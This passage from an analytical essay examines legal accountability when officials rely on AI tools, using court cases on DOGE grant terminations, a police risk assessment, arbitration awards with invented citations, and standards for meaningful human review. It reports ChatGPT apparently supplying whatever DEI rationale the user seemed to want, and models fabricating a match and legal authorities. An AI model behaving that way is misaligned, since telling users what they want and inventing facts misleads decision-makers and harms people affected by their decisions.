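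ChatGPT connected almost anything with DEI. It answered yes for a whaling museum that wanted to offer visitors an "inclusive" experience, for the digitisation of old Boston Pops concert broadcasts, which would share "valuable cultural heritage", and for a documentary about Jewish women forced into slave labour during the Holocaust. McMahon suggests that the model may have inferred which answer Fox wanted and supplied reasons to match. This is plausible, but the court did not need to establish whether it was true and did not do so.

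Fox combined these answers with the staff ratings in a list, which he sent to McDonald without telling him that ChatGPT had written the explanations. McDonald saw that some of the explanations made no sense. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare the projects whose entries showed no DEI component, but added that "it's your decision on whether to discontinue funding any of the projects". Cavanaugh later testified that he and Fox had rejected the request. DOGE staff drafted the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. They spared only about 40 of the grants awarded under President Biden.

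In court, the government argued that McDonald had made the decisions and DOGE had only advised him. McDonald called himself "the final decider", but he could not explain why some grants were kept and others terminated, and his own email contradicted his claim. McMahon called his signature "simply a fig leaf". The terminations had no legal basis, because Congress had given the power over grants to the chair and none to DOGE. The first premise of the argument from the signature is false in this case, because the chair neither decided nor signed.

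Ms A's official did sign, and nobody would have stopped them from granting the supplement, so this part of the ruling doesn't directly help her. But McMahon also doubted that someone who can't explain why cases came out differently was exercising meaningful authority over them. An official who signs 40 prepared decisions a day might not be able to explain the differences either. Whether that amounts to unlawful delegation is a separate legal question.

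The government also argued that if the classifications discriminated against certain viewpoints, ChatGPT was responsible, since Fox had used it only to bring out the "context" in which a grant might relate to DEI. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this defence too. DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt, set the criterion and adopted the answers wholesale. Neither Fox nor the government could name a single grant for which he had read ChatGPT's reason, disagreed with it and kept the funding. She compared the defence to that of a lawyer who files invented case citations and blames the chatbot. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) quotes the holding that the classifications are "the Government's own for constitutional purposes".

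McMahon found that DOGE had ended 1,057 grants solely because of their perceived connections with DEI. She held that this violated the constitutional right to free speech, and that sorting grants by the race, religion or sex of the people they dealt with violated the guarantee of equal protection.

The ruling leaves authorities little room to disown a tool's output. The output becomes theirs by approval if officials review and keep it, or by adoption if they use it without review, as Fox did. It is less clear how far this reasoning extends beyond the case. Fox had asked a loaded question and testified that he agreed with several of the answers, so the government was trying to disown conclusions that its staff had defended under oath. Nobody in Ms A's city asked the tool to leave out medical letters, and the error there is a mistake of fact rather than an unconstitutional purpose. Even so,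 it is hard to see how the city could disown a false sentence in its own letter.

McMahon ruled on a question about the state, and her ruling does little to establish which individuals were at fault. The plaintiffs sued Fox and Cavanaugh in their official capacities, so neither man has to pay anything personally. They did have to explain themselves under questioning, but only after the court ordered a fuller search. It ordered that search because the 27 documents the government first produced showed no use of AI.

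McDonald's share of the blame is harder to judge. He knew that some of the reasons were bad, but according to McMahon's findings he had no power to save the grants. Fox was also hurrying him by claiming "pressure from the top", though Cavanaugh later admitted that they had received none from the White House. It would be unfair to blame McDonald for choosing which grants to cut. But he could have refused to let DOGE use his name, which would at least have shown the grant-holders who was making the decisions.

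The Authors Guild, one of the plaintiffs, reports that the court ordered the government to withdraw every termination letter and restore the grants of about 1,400 recipients. The order does not require immediate payment, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. The government appealed on 6 July 2026. The American Council of Learned Societies, another plaintiff, told grant-holders to continue their paperwork because the government had to comply during the appeal. A higher court may still overturn the ruling, and other US courts are free to disagree with it.

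### Italy's rule that names a person

McMahon attributed the outputs to the government, whereas Italian legislation makes an individual responsible. Law 132 of 23 September 2025 sets out general principles for AI and calls for its use to be human-centred (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 14, on public administration, was Article 13 of the bill when an Italian Senate paper summarised it as requiring authorities to use AI to support their decisions and to respect the autonomy and decision-making power of the person. That person remains solely responsible for the decisions and proceedings in which the authority has used AI.

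The meaning of Article 14 depends on whether "only" excludes the machine or other people. If it excludes the machine, the article prevents an official from answering a complaint with "the system decided", and few people would object to that. If it excludes other people, the official who signs would also be responsible for the mistakes of those who chose, tested and configured the tool. Ms A's official would then be the only person responsible for an omission that they could hardly have seen, which is very close to what Elish describes.

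Other Italian law supports the narrower reading. Article 28 of the Constitution makes officials directly liable for acts that violate people's rights, and extends the civil liability to the state and other public bodies. An ordinary law can't remove that liability, so an Italian Ms A could still claim against her city. Law 241 of 1990 also requires an authority to assign each administrative proceeding to a particular official, whose name the people concerned can learn. Article 14 therefore seems to preserve an existing duty when an authority uses an AI tool, rather than create a new kind of liability.

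But the official in charge of a proceeding may not be the one who adopts the final decision. In Ms A's office, the caseworker would probably be in charge of the proceeding, and the official who signed would probably be the one who adopted the decision. A rule about "the person" doesn't settle which of them must account for the missing letter, and it doesn't cover the manager who launched the tool despite the testers' warning.

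The American and Italian approaches can be used together because they serve different purposes. Attributing the output to the state lets Ms A seek redress from a body that can repair the damage, without having to prove which employee made the mistake. Naming an official gives her someone to question. However, the authority may name an official and do nothing more, and blaming that official is fair only if the authority also provides the necessary information, power and time.

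### The football match that never took place

The chief constable of West Midlands Police in England had to answer for an AI error that he had apparently not made. As Anderson reports in *Deny, deny, admit* (2026), Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group met in October 2025 to discuss an upcoming match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. Maccabi's supporters were then barred from attending. The police had supplied a risk assessment that referred to an earlier match between Maccabi Tel Aviv and West Ham, which had never taken place.

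Members of Parliament wanted to know how an invented match had got into the assessment. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, first attributed the mistake to "one individual doing one Google search", according to Inside World Football's *West Midlands Police apologises for Aston Villa-Maccabi Tel Aviv debacle*. He also insisted that the police "do not use AI", as PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament* reports. In January 2026 he corrected this in a letter to the chair of the Home Affairs Committee. While preparing for an inquiry by the police inspectorate, he had learned that the match came from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant.

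On 14 January, UnHerd (2026) reported that the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, no longer had confidence in Guildford, the head of the force. He then retired, according to a headline on *UK Police Blame Microsoft Copilot AI for Fabricated Football Match*, a page on the news aggregator Feedbagel. The force apologised and suspended the tool, and an official review followed, according to *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents.

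It is unclear how much the invented match contributed to the ban. The OECD entry states that the false information led to the ban, while Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error* says only that it helped to justify the decision. A risk assessment normally contains more than one item, and the group might have reached the same result without this one. Even then, the police would have had to answer for giving the group information about a fictional match.

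The person who put the match into the assessment is easier to blame than Ms A's official. Anyone can look up a fixture within a minute, but nothing the official read showed that a letter was missing. Anyone whose job was to check the assessment before it left the force is easier to blame for the same reason. Guildford nevertheless first blamed the whole failure on one unnamed employee. Even if that employee had only used Google, that would not have explained why nobody else noticed the error.

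Under the three conditions, it is much fairer to blame Guildford for what he told Parliament than for the invented match. A chief constable can't be expected to check every fixture in every report. But he repeatedly denied the use of AI over several weeks, although he had the authority and ample time to order a search of his force's records.

His case also supports the reply that somebody has to be named. The committee had one person whose duty was to explain the assessment, so when his explanation didn't hold up, he had to give another, even though he had not typed the question into Copilot.

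## When relying on a tool amounts to handing over the decision

Ms A's official had the power to refuse her the supplement and signed the refusal, but it could still be unlawful if the official let the tool make the decision. Many legal systems bar someone who holds a power to decide from passing it on without authority. Common-law lawyers know this rule by the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate". Whoever created the housing supplement delegated decisions about it to certain city officials, who can't delegate them again without authority.

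Legislators usually choose a particular decision-maker for a reason, such as expertise, independence or voters' power to remove them. That choice would mean little if the decision-maker could give the work to anyone. The rule also protects the right to be heard, because Ms A gains nothing from explaining her situation to one official if somebody else decides without knowing what she said.

The rule has never required decision-makers to do everything themselves. According to a commentary on the legal news site Mondaq, in Canada it covers decisions that involve real discretion or judgement, but not purely administrative work. A statute can also expressly or implicitly allow a decision-maker to delegate the power, as long as the recipient gets standards or rules to follow. In Ms A's office, anyone could register the application, add up the bank statements or look up the income limit. Deciding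 whether dialysis equipment creates a medical need for a second bedroom takes judgement, so the rule applies to that step.

A program can't hold a legal power, so some lawyers prefer to say that the official failed to exercise the power rather than delegated it. Either way, the complaint is that nobody exercised the judgement the law required.

### Deciding through staff

Courts accepted long before AI that officials rely on work they haven't done themselves. In the English case *Carltona v Commissioners of Works* (1943), the wartime government had requisitioned a factory, and the owners unsuccessfully objected that an official had signed the order instead of the minister. *Government Powers* (2020), a seminar by barristers at FTB Chambers, quotes the judge, Lord Greene, as saying that ministers' functions are "so multifarious that no minister could ever personally attend to them".

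Under *Carltona*, a minister needn't look at a file that an official has handled, because the official's judgement replaces the minister's. This doesn't justify an official in not looking at a file that a tool has handled, because the principle replaces one person's judgement with another person's. Landmark Chambers' *The Gerry Adams judgment* quotes Lord Greene's reference to "responsible officials of the department". Parliament can question the minister, who can question the official, and the official can say what they thought about the factory in that case. A language model can also produce an answer, but nobody can hold it to that answer.

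*Carltona* also has limits. In *R v Adams* (2020), the UK Supreme Court held that a 1970s order to detain Gerry Adams without trial was invalid, because the law required the Secretary of State to consider it personally and a junior minister had signed it. Landmark Chambers expected the judgment to leave many other decisions by officials open to challenge.

*Carltona* settles who may sign but not how much the signer has to know. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question in *Morgan v. United States* (1936), part of a long dispute over livestock sales. The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum rates that agencies could charge for selling animals at a stockyard, under an act that required a full hearing first. The agencies alleged that he had neither heard nor read the evidence and knew the case only from talking to his staff. The Court held that he had to answer this allegation,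 and that his own statement that he had followed the procedure did not settle the matter. Staff may sift and analyse the evidence, but the deciding officer must consider and appraise it, according to LexPlug's *Morgan v. United States*, a summary for law students.

When the dispute returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1938, the agencies' lawyers argued that staff who sift evidence must cover all of it, present both sides fairly and leave the Secretary to choose between them. This was an argument, not a ruling, but it fits Ms A's case well, because a summary that includes her rent but leaves out her consultant's letter already favours one side.

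The Secretary testified that he had dipped into the record, read the agencies' written arguments and discussed the proposed findings with his staff. The Court later annulled his order because the agencies had never had a fair chance to answer the government's case. In 1941, it added that nobody should have questioned him about how he reached his decision, just as nobody may question a judge about how they reached a ruling. American law therefore requires officials to consider the evidence but makes it hard to find out whether they did.

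The *Morgan* cases concerned a trial-like procedure, and the law may require less for a routine application like Ms A's. Still, the cases make it difficult to claim that relying on prepared work is always lawful or always unlawful. A fair summary helps an official appraise the evidence, but an official who looks at none of the evidence and has no good reason to trust the summary has not appraised it.

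### The arbitrator who cited cases that don't exist

In April 2026, the Quebec Superior Court applied the rule to an arbitration award that a language model had apparently helped to write, in *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) v. Santé Québec* (2026). A commentary on Wolters Kluwer's arbitration blog, *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, describes this as apparently the first time a state court has set aside an arbitration award drafted by AI.

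Centre de Santé Osman, a company that houses and cares for adults on behalf of a Montreal health authority, claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for a period when it had beds ready but received no payment. The authority gave its final refusal in November 2021. Under their agreement, Osman or its association, ARIHQ, had 90 days to give written notice of a disagreement. ARIHQ sent the notice in August 2024. The case then went to an arbitrator, a private decision-maker whom the two sides chose together from a list of ten.

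Quebec law gives people three years to sue over a broken contract and forbids them to agree on a different period. The arbitrator had to decide whether the 90-day limit was valid despite this rule. After a half-day hearing, he held that it was and dismissed the claim as too late. He cited one scholarly article, three court decisions and one earlier arbitration award in support.

None of the five authorities the arbitrator relied on in his own reasoning existed. Nobody could find the article, and the reference numbers of the court decisions led to unrelated cases. Quebec's legal information service confirmed that the arbitration award he cited did not exist. A real decision had a similar number, but its 30-day limit came from the province's labour code, whereas the arbitrator had cited his source for a limit set by contract. The other cases in his award appeared only in his summary of the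 two sides' arguments.

Quebec's courts may not re-examine the merits of an arbitration, even when the result is surprising or legally weak, so the judge, Martin Sheehan, could not annul the award merely because the arbitrator had got the law wrong. Sheehan rejected the argument that the 90-day limit was contrary to public policy, because the province's Court of Appeal had upheld a similar notice clause in a construction contract. The arbitrator's conclusion may therefore have been correct, and he could have cited a real case for it.

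Osman and ARIHQ won on procedural grounds. Sheehan reasoned that people who choose an arbitrator are entitled to a decision by that person. An arbitrator may use researchers, clerks, translators and the notes of the parties' lawyers, and may consult colleagues. Sheehan saw nothing inherently wrong with using a reliable AI tool, and noted that lawyers increasingly use language models to summarise documents, search case law and polish text. But the arbitrator must stay in charge of the reasons, and nobody else may take over writing them.

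The health authority objected that without an expert witness the court couldn't conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. Sheehan answered that civil cases require only proof on a balance of probabilities. He inferred from the invented citations that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The Mondaq commentary states as fact that the arbitrator relied on AI. Ziegler and Cyr (2026), in *Québec Superior Court annuls arbitral award due to fictitious authorities*, more cautiously call the cases "likely generated by AI".

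Five invented authorities are almost conclusive evidence that nobody looked them up, but weaker evidence about who chose the outcome, because an arbitrator could make up his mind at the hearing and then let a tool find the citations. Sheehan's best answer to this is the point, taken from an earlier Court of Appeal judgment, that people often discover their first impression was wrong only when they try to write down their reasons. An arbitrator who skips writing the reasons has therefore skipped part of the deciding, even if the first impression was his own.

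Sheehan held that a court deciding whether to annul an award over invented citations has to consider how serious the breach was, whether it damaged the integrity of the procedure and how far it affected the result. A minor use of AI, or an error on a side issue, might not justify annulment. In this case the whole argument relied on the invented authorities, and checking them might have led the arbitrator to reconsider. Sheehan annulled the award and gave the two sides 60 days to choose a new arbitrator. Osman didn't get its money, and the new arbitrator may well find that its notice came too late.

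### How far the ruling carries over to officials

Two of Sheehan's reasons apply only weakly to Ms A's case, because a public official decided it rather than an arbitrator. Ms A didn't choose that official. Unlike arbitrators, officials don't normally have to keep their deliberations secret, and an official who discusses a difficult file with a colleague is usually doing a good job.

His other two reasons, careful reasoning and public confidence, apply to officials as well. He quoted *Baker*, a 1999 Supreme Court of Canada judgment about an immigration decision, on the value of written reasons. But *Baker* also shows that officials have more freedom than arbitrators. The court accepted a junior officer's notes as the reasons for a more senior officer's decision, so an official in Canada doesn't have to write every sentence personally. The court then set the decision aside because the notes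 gave an impression of bias, which means that an authority that adopts someone else's reasons also takes on their faults.

The health authority had cited rulings in which Canada's Federal Court rejected complaints about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that shows immigration officers information from the files they decide. Sheehan replied that those complaints had failed because the evidence showed that an officer, not the software, had made the decision. He also quoted the immigration department's assurance that Chinook contains no AI and that officers always review everything an applicant has sent. The Chinook rulings would be much less help to an authority whose officials don't review everything.

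The remedy is the least certain part. Sheehan noted that a court reviewing an official's decision applies a different test, usually whether the decision was reasonable, and that a reasonable decision might survive a breach of procedure, but he left the point open. BLG's *The Superior Court of Québec sets aside an arbitral award* (2026), a law firm's article, extends his guidance to judges, and the Mondaq commentary extends it to administrative adjudicators. Both extensions are sensible, but a first-instance judgment about a private arbitration establishes neither.

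Canadian guidance is stricter for judges than for officials. *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* (Lee, 2026) describes rules that Quebec's courts adopted together after a newspaper found invented cases in a judge's decision. Judges may use AI to correct or translate text they have written, but not to analyse facts, assess evidence or draft reasons. Federal officials may use AI for such work if their department follows the Directive on Automated Decision-Making. A survey on Mondaq of the Canadian guidance suggests that a department's failure to follow the Directive could count against the reasonableness of its decision.

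### A phantom quotation with no proof of AI

In November 2026, Canada's Federal Court reviewed a government adjudicator's decision to take away Dezso Horvath's refugee protection. Horvath, a Hungarian, had received it in 2016. The adjudicator, a member of the Immigration and Refugee Board's Refugee Protection Division, revoked it in December 2024 because of a harassment case against Horvath in Hungary. People who have committed a serious non-political crime abroad can't be refugees, so the outcome depended largely on whether harassment is a serious enough crime.

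*Adjudicator relied on ‘phantom’ citation to remove refugee status* (Mach, 2026) reports that the adjudicator settled whether criminal harassment was a serious non-political crime with a quotation attributed to the Federal Court: "Canadian Courts have consistently held that criminal harassment is a serious non-political crime." The adjudicator gave no reference, and Justice Angus Grant found that his court had never written the sentence. He would have overlooked a forgotten reference or a fair paraphrase of real case law, but this was a direct quotation from an apparently non-existent ruling on the question the adjudicator had to decide.

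According to Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence fantôme à la SPR* (2026), the government's lawyer had also noticed the error and called it a typo. Grant didn't accept that. He wrote that he didn't know how the quotation had come about or what part it had played in the member's thinking, and he held that it undermined the reasonableness of the decision. He also found other faults, including that the member had ignored Horvath's actual sentence of 180 hours of community work. The case went back to a different decision-maker.

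Nobody showed that the member had used AI, and nobody raised the possibility in court. Horvath's lawyer told Mach that he doesn't believe a tool was involved. He thinks the member carelessly misread the large amount of case law that the government had supplied. The Board says it directs members not to use AI in their decisions, but that policy doesn't show whether this member did. Western Standard's *Canada’s immigration system grapples with rise in AI-generated asylum claims* reports that the Board is exploring AI for summaries and case files.

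If the lawyer is right, people can produce phantom authorities without a machine, which slightly weakens Sheehan's inference in Quebec. Still, five false references with plausible numbers look much more like a language model's work than one unreferenced sentence does. Horvath won without having to prove where the quotation came from. Ms A could likewise win a challenge to the false statement in her refusal without proving, or even knowing, that a tool wrote it.

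### Two officials and one letter

In both Canadian cases, readers could see that something was wrong with the text. It is harder to say what is wrong with a decision when its text has no faults. Suppose two other tenants in Ms A's city apply for the supplement with identical files. Both live alone with two bedrooms, and neither has a medical need. The tool drafts the same accurate refusal for both.

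Berg, the official in one case, reads all 60 pages, looks up the rule, considers whether anything in the file could justify a second bedroom and concludes that nothing does. She signs the draft without changing it. Holt, the official in the other case, checks the name and address and signs. Berg's refusal is lawful, but lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Holt's is.

The best argument that Holt's refusal is unlawful is that he never used his power. The law entitled the tenant to an official's decision, and she got a program's output with an official's name on it. The output was correct, but for Holt that was luck, because he would have signed the same refusal if page 41 had contained a consultant's letter. Berg would have found the letter. The *Morgan* allegation didn't depend on whether the Secretary's rates were too low, and Sheehan annulled an award that may have been right.

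Someone who considers Holt merely careless would answer that he had the power to refuse, intended to refuse and did refuse. He owed his employer more attention, and the city can discipline him, but the tenant received what the law prescribes. Courts often decline to undo a decision when the outcome would have been the same, and in England and Wales they must normally refuse a remedy if the same outcome was highly likely. Holt also signs approvals in the same way, so calling this refusal unlawful would mean that hundreds of tenants who are entitled to their supplement receive it through unlawful decisions.

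One could also argue that Holt did nothing wrong. The rule against delegation covers judgement, and the case of a single person with two bedrooms and no medical need requires none. Nobody expects Holt to recalculate the rent by hand. If the city has tested the tool thoroughly and told its staff to rely on it in simple cases, he was following a reasonable instruction.

This last argument works only if somebody already knows the case is simple. The file is simple only if it contains no sign of a medical need, and in Holt's case no person had checked. If a junior colleague had read the file and written Holt a note, at least one person would have seen page 41, and Holt could have asked that colleague about it. With the tool, it is possible that nobody has read the file. The city could defend Holt's method only as automation that the law allows.

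For a benefit with a medical exception, the argument that Holt's refusal is unlawful seems the strongest, although a court might well let it stand. The argument from carelessness is mostly about remedies. It gives good reasons not to undo a correct decision, but doesn't show that Holt made the decision. Courts in different countries would probably disagree about this, and few have had to consider it, because a tenant who receives a correct refusal rarely has reason to suspect that nobody read her file.

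Berg adopted the draft because her own thinking supported it, whereas Holt used it as a substitute for thinking. The letters are identical, so neither the tenants nor a judge who has only the letters can tell which official handled a case. A made-up citation can be a sign that nobody checked a text, but a text without one may also be unchecked. As tools make fewer visible mistakes, unread drafts will become harder to recognise, even though officials may be reading less.

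Asking the official to explain the decision afterwards can help, as it did when the head of the humanities agency couldn't say why some grants had survived. But Holt could prepare by reading the file on the morning of the hearing. Changes to the draft aren't reliable evidence either, since Berg left a correct text unchanged and Holt could have replaced two words in the first paragraph without reading the second.

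## What makes a human review real

Nobody can tell from two identical letters that Berg read the file and Holt didn't. But their city can check whether Holt could have found a consultant's letter if his tenant had sent one. If he couldn't open the files, or had two minutes for each, the drafts went unread because of how the office works, and replacing him with someone more conscientious would change little.

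A meaningful review is a check by someone with the information, skill, time and authority to reach a different result. A public body can provide these conditions, but the official still has to do the checking, and Holt may have had everything that Berg had. Without these conditions, even Berg would have had to sign without knowing what was in the file.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs the source documents as well as the tool's account of them. An office can allow access to these documents but still make them hard to use. For example, the review screen may show the summary, the draft and an approve button, while the file is in an older system with its own login, as a single 60-page scan.

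Subject knowledge lets a reviewer recognise which pages in a file matter. Suppose the city hires temporary staff to clear a backlog and gives them a day's training on the software. One of them might read the consultant's letter in Ms A's file and move on, because they don't know that the rule has a medical exception. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, makes a similar point in its TechDispatch paper *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It gives the examples of medical scans and credit scores, which a reviewer without expertise in the field may be unable to challenge.

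An official can know housing law well and still not know how the tool fails, and training that covers only how to operate it won't teach them. The EDPS recommends showing staff cases where the system was wrong, and cites research suggesting that this can reduce automation bias. An official who had seen a few summaries with a page missing would be more suspicious of a draft stating that there is no evidence of a medical need.

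The time a reviewer needs depends on the question. In EDPS's example, confirming that a photo shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Targets are often the clearest sign that an office doesn't allow enough time. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes that benefit recipients had reported and sent debt notices when they didn't match. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to EDPS, investigations found that many employees processed them without proper review, partly because internal targets put volume before accuracy.

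The reviewer also needs the authority to depart from the output, without being punished for using it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers could change a category, but EDPS reports that they had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities.

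Smaller penalties can also discourage officials from departing from the tool's proposal, such as an extra form, a call from the team leader or a lower place in the monthly table of closed cases. Freedom from penalty means that the office judges an official who wrongly departs from the proposal no more harshly than one who wrongly approves it. It doesn't protect an official who grants the supplement to a cousin.

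Finally, the review has to come before the decision takes effect. If the city's system sends letters overnight and Berg reads the files the next morning, she can withdraw a wrong refusal, but Ms A may already have told her landlord that she can't pay.

Some of these conditions can partly make up for others. For example, a searchable file reduces the time a reviewer needs. But extra time doesn't help an official who isn't allowed to change the result.

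Even under good conditions, a person may be unable to give a real review to a system that does the job better than they can. Lisanne Bainbridge, in a 1983 paper that EDPS quotes, pointed out that organisations install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. She argued that the operator can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. This is a serious problem for a risk score calculated from thousands of past cases. It is less serious for Ms A's tool, whose main advantage is speed. Berg can read a file and find what matters herself, but she can't do it 40 times a day.

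### Proofreading, monitoring and appeal

A proofreader checks names, dates, tone and consistency between paragraphs. An official could improve Ms A's refusal letter considerably this way and still leave the false statement about her medical need uncorrected. The corrections would make it look as if someone had reviewed the case thoroughly.

Monitoring checks how the tool performs across many cases. Examples include the Home Office's sample of asylum summaries and a study of whether a tool's mistakes fall mainly on one group. Monitoring can reveal patterns that no single reviewer would notice, such as a tendency to drop one-page documents. But the EDPS warns that sampling checks past decisions, which may already have done harm, and that people outside the sample may get no correction.

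The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, takes a similar view in its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. Designing the system doesn't count, since it happens long before any decision about a particular person. Entering the data and leaving the rest to the system isn't enough either, so uploading Ms A's 60 pages didn't count as a review by her caseworker.

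An appeal can be more thorough and independent than a review, but it comes after the decision, and the applicant has to start it. The ICO gives the example of a bank that sets credit limits automatically and has a person look at a case only if the customer complains. It concludes that these decisions lack meaningful human involvement. In the housing office, a tenant who isn't sure which papers she sent might believe a letter that says her file contains no medical evidence, and never object.

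### How the law and official advice differ

Article 14(4) of the EU's AI Act mainly concerns how providers design high-risk systems. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output in a particular case, and to stop the system. These features don't ensure that staff have time to use them. Under Article 26(2), the public body using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. For benefits systems, these legal duties apply only from December 2027.

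Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The Act's rules on automated decisions took full effect on 5 February 2026. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. With Parliament's approval, a minister can also make regulations that treat particular kinds of case as having or lacking meaningful human involvement.

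The same Act uses a weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. Holt would pass that test because he had the opportunity, even though he didn't use it. For other public authorities, the Act requires a person to be meaningfully involved, so an unused opportunity shouldn't be enough.

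However, the UK test only determines which rules apply to a decision, and doesn't oblige anyone to review it in advance. If a significant decision is solely automated, the authority must tell the person about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London Councils, argues that the Act has weakened the incentive to involve people earlier. Authorities used to build human involvement into the process to avoid a general ban on solely automated decisions, but that ban now remains only for sensitive data such as health information. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change, "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

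The exception for health data would matter to Ms A if her city were in the UK. The two tenants whose cases Berg and Holt handled had no medical need, so a council might be free to automate their decisions. Ms A's file contains a letter about dialysis, and the council could fully automate a decision based on it only under narrow conditions, such as when a law authorises this for reasons of substantial public interest. But the council can't see that the restriction may apply unless it knows about the letter. If it relied on the tool's summary, it would treat her like the other two.

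ICO's draft guidance fills in some of what the Act leaves open. It gives five criteria:

- The person assesses the decision at a point where this can actually affect the outcome.
- They are able to influence the outcome.
- They have the discretion and authority to alter the decision.
- They have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks.
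- They take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer should apply these criteria to every decision about a person, and the organisation should record how the reviewer was involved. The criteria aren't exhaustive, and more detail would help, since the ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

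The guidance is advisory and still provisional. The consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reports that ICO planned to publish the final version in the summer. ICO still called its guidance on automated decisions "forthcoming" in *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November. ICO must also write a statutory code of practice, which Mondaq doesn't expect to take effect until 2027. The code will carry more weight than the guidance because courts will have to take it into account.

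The EDPS paper is also advice and expressly avoids legal interpretation, but it is the most demanding of these texts. It adopts four conditions from Sterz and colleagues (2024). The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the relevant information, the agency to override the system and "fitting intentions", meaning they are trying to prevent harm. EDPS adds duties for the employer, including giving reviewers enough time and protecting them from consequences. Where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, EDPS wants the organisation to treat the system as if it made the decisions itself.

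| What the reviewer needs | AI Act, Articles 14(4) and 26(2) | ICO draft guidance | EDPS paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source documents | Not named | Relevant data behind the decision | Information needed to evaluate the output |
| Subject knowledge | Necessary competence | Not named separately | Expertise in the field |
| Understanding of the tool's limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Time | Not named | Not named | Yes |
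| Authority to depart | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom from penalty | Not named | Not named | Yes |
| Action before the decision takes effect | Not expressly | Yes | Yes |

Only the EDPS paper lists time and freedom from penalty, the two conditions that depend most on how managers run the office. A court could still interpret the word "meaningful" to require both. Shoosmiths describes an Austrian judgment in which the court looked at working practices when it considered whether decisions were solely automated. The court gave weight to training advisers to assess cases independently, routine scrutiny of results, record-keeping, independent review and moderation of decisions. It also gave weight to discussing the outcome with the person concerned, which might have been enough in Ms A's case because she would have mentioned the dialysis.

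### A summary, ten seconds and a written reason

An official who sees only a summary may still notice some errors, such as a draft that uses last year's income limit or a refusal that doesn't follow from the facts. But they can review only the reasoning, not the evidence on which Ms A's case depended.

The official in Ms A's case would meet the ICO's criterion about relevant data on a narrow reading, because the official took into account the rent, income and flat size on which the refusal was based. But the refusal was flawed because it left out the consultant's letter. The final guidance would be clearer if it also mentioned relevant data that the system left out.

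In one of ICO's examples, an automatic clocking-in system flags an employee for repeated lateness, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. ICO counts this as meaningful involvement. The manager is better placed than Ms A's official, because the manager sees the attendance data itself rather than a language model's selection. Still, the clocking-in times wouldn't show that the employee was late because of a hospital appointment, so a careful manager would ask the employee before issuing a warning.

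A reviewer can approve a case in ten seconds and be right without having really reviewed it. At that speed, Holt would finish his 40 cases in less than seven minutes, and he would have to read a 60-page file at six pages a second. But ten seconds may be enough for a parking permit if the only open question is whether an address lies inside the zone, and the official has the proof of address and the map on the screen.

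A correct decision doesn't show that the review was real either. The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. By that definition, Berg's hour of reading achieved no more than Holt's quick signature, because the refusal was already correct. The definition makes more sense when applied to a reviewer's work over many cases, because Berg would eventually notice a missing letter that Holt would overlook.

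An office could plant errors to find out whether quick approvals are real reviews. EDPS describes X-ray screening software that inserts images of fake threats at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the screeners whether they caught them. A benefits office could similarly remove an important fact from an occasional summary, as long as it stopped the case before a letter went out.

A rule that makes officials justify disagreement but not agreement is harder to judge. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied Avola, a fixed-rule program that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch municipality assess whether people qualify for welfare benefits. According to the municipality's algorithm register, a public list of the algorithms it uses, Avola makes no decisions automatically and the caseworker has the final say.

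The researchers worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two members of ombudsman staff and two people from civil society organisations. One of the civil society participants, a legal adviser, noted that the register couldn't show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that caseworkers may be short of time and may have to justify in writing any departure from Avola, with quality assurance staff checking the justification. This was a cautious remark from an outsider, and none of the eight participants was a caseworker, so it doesn't establish how the office works or how often such pressures lead caseworkers to follow Avola.

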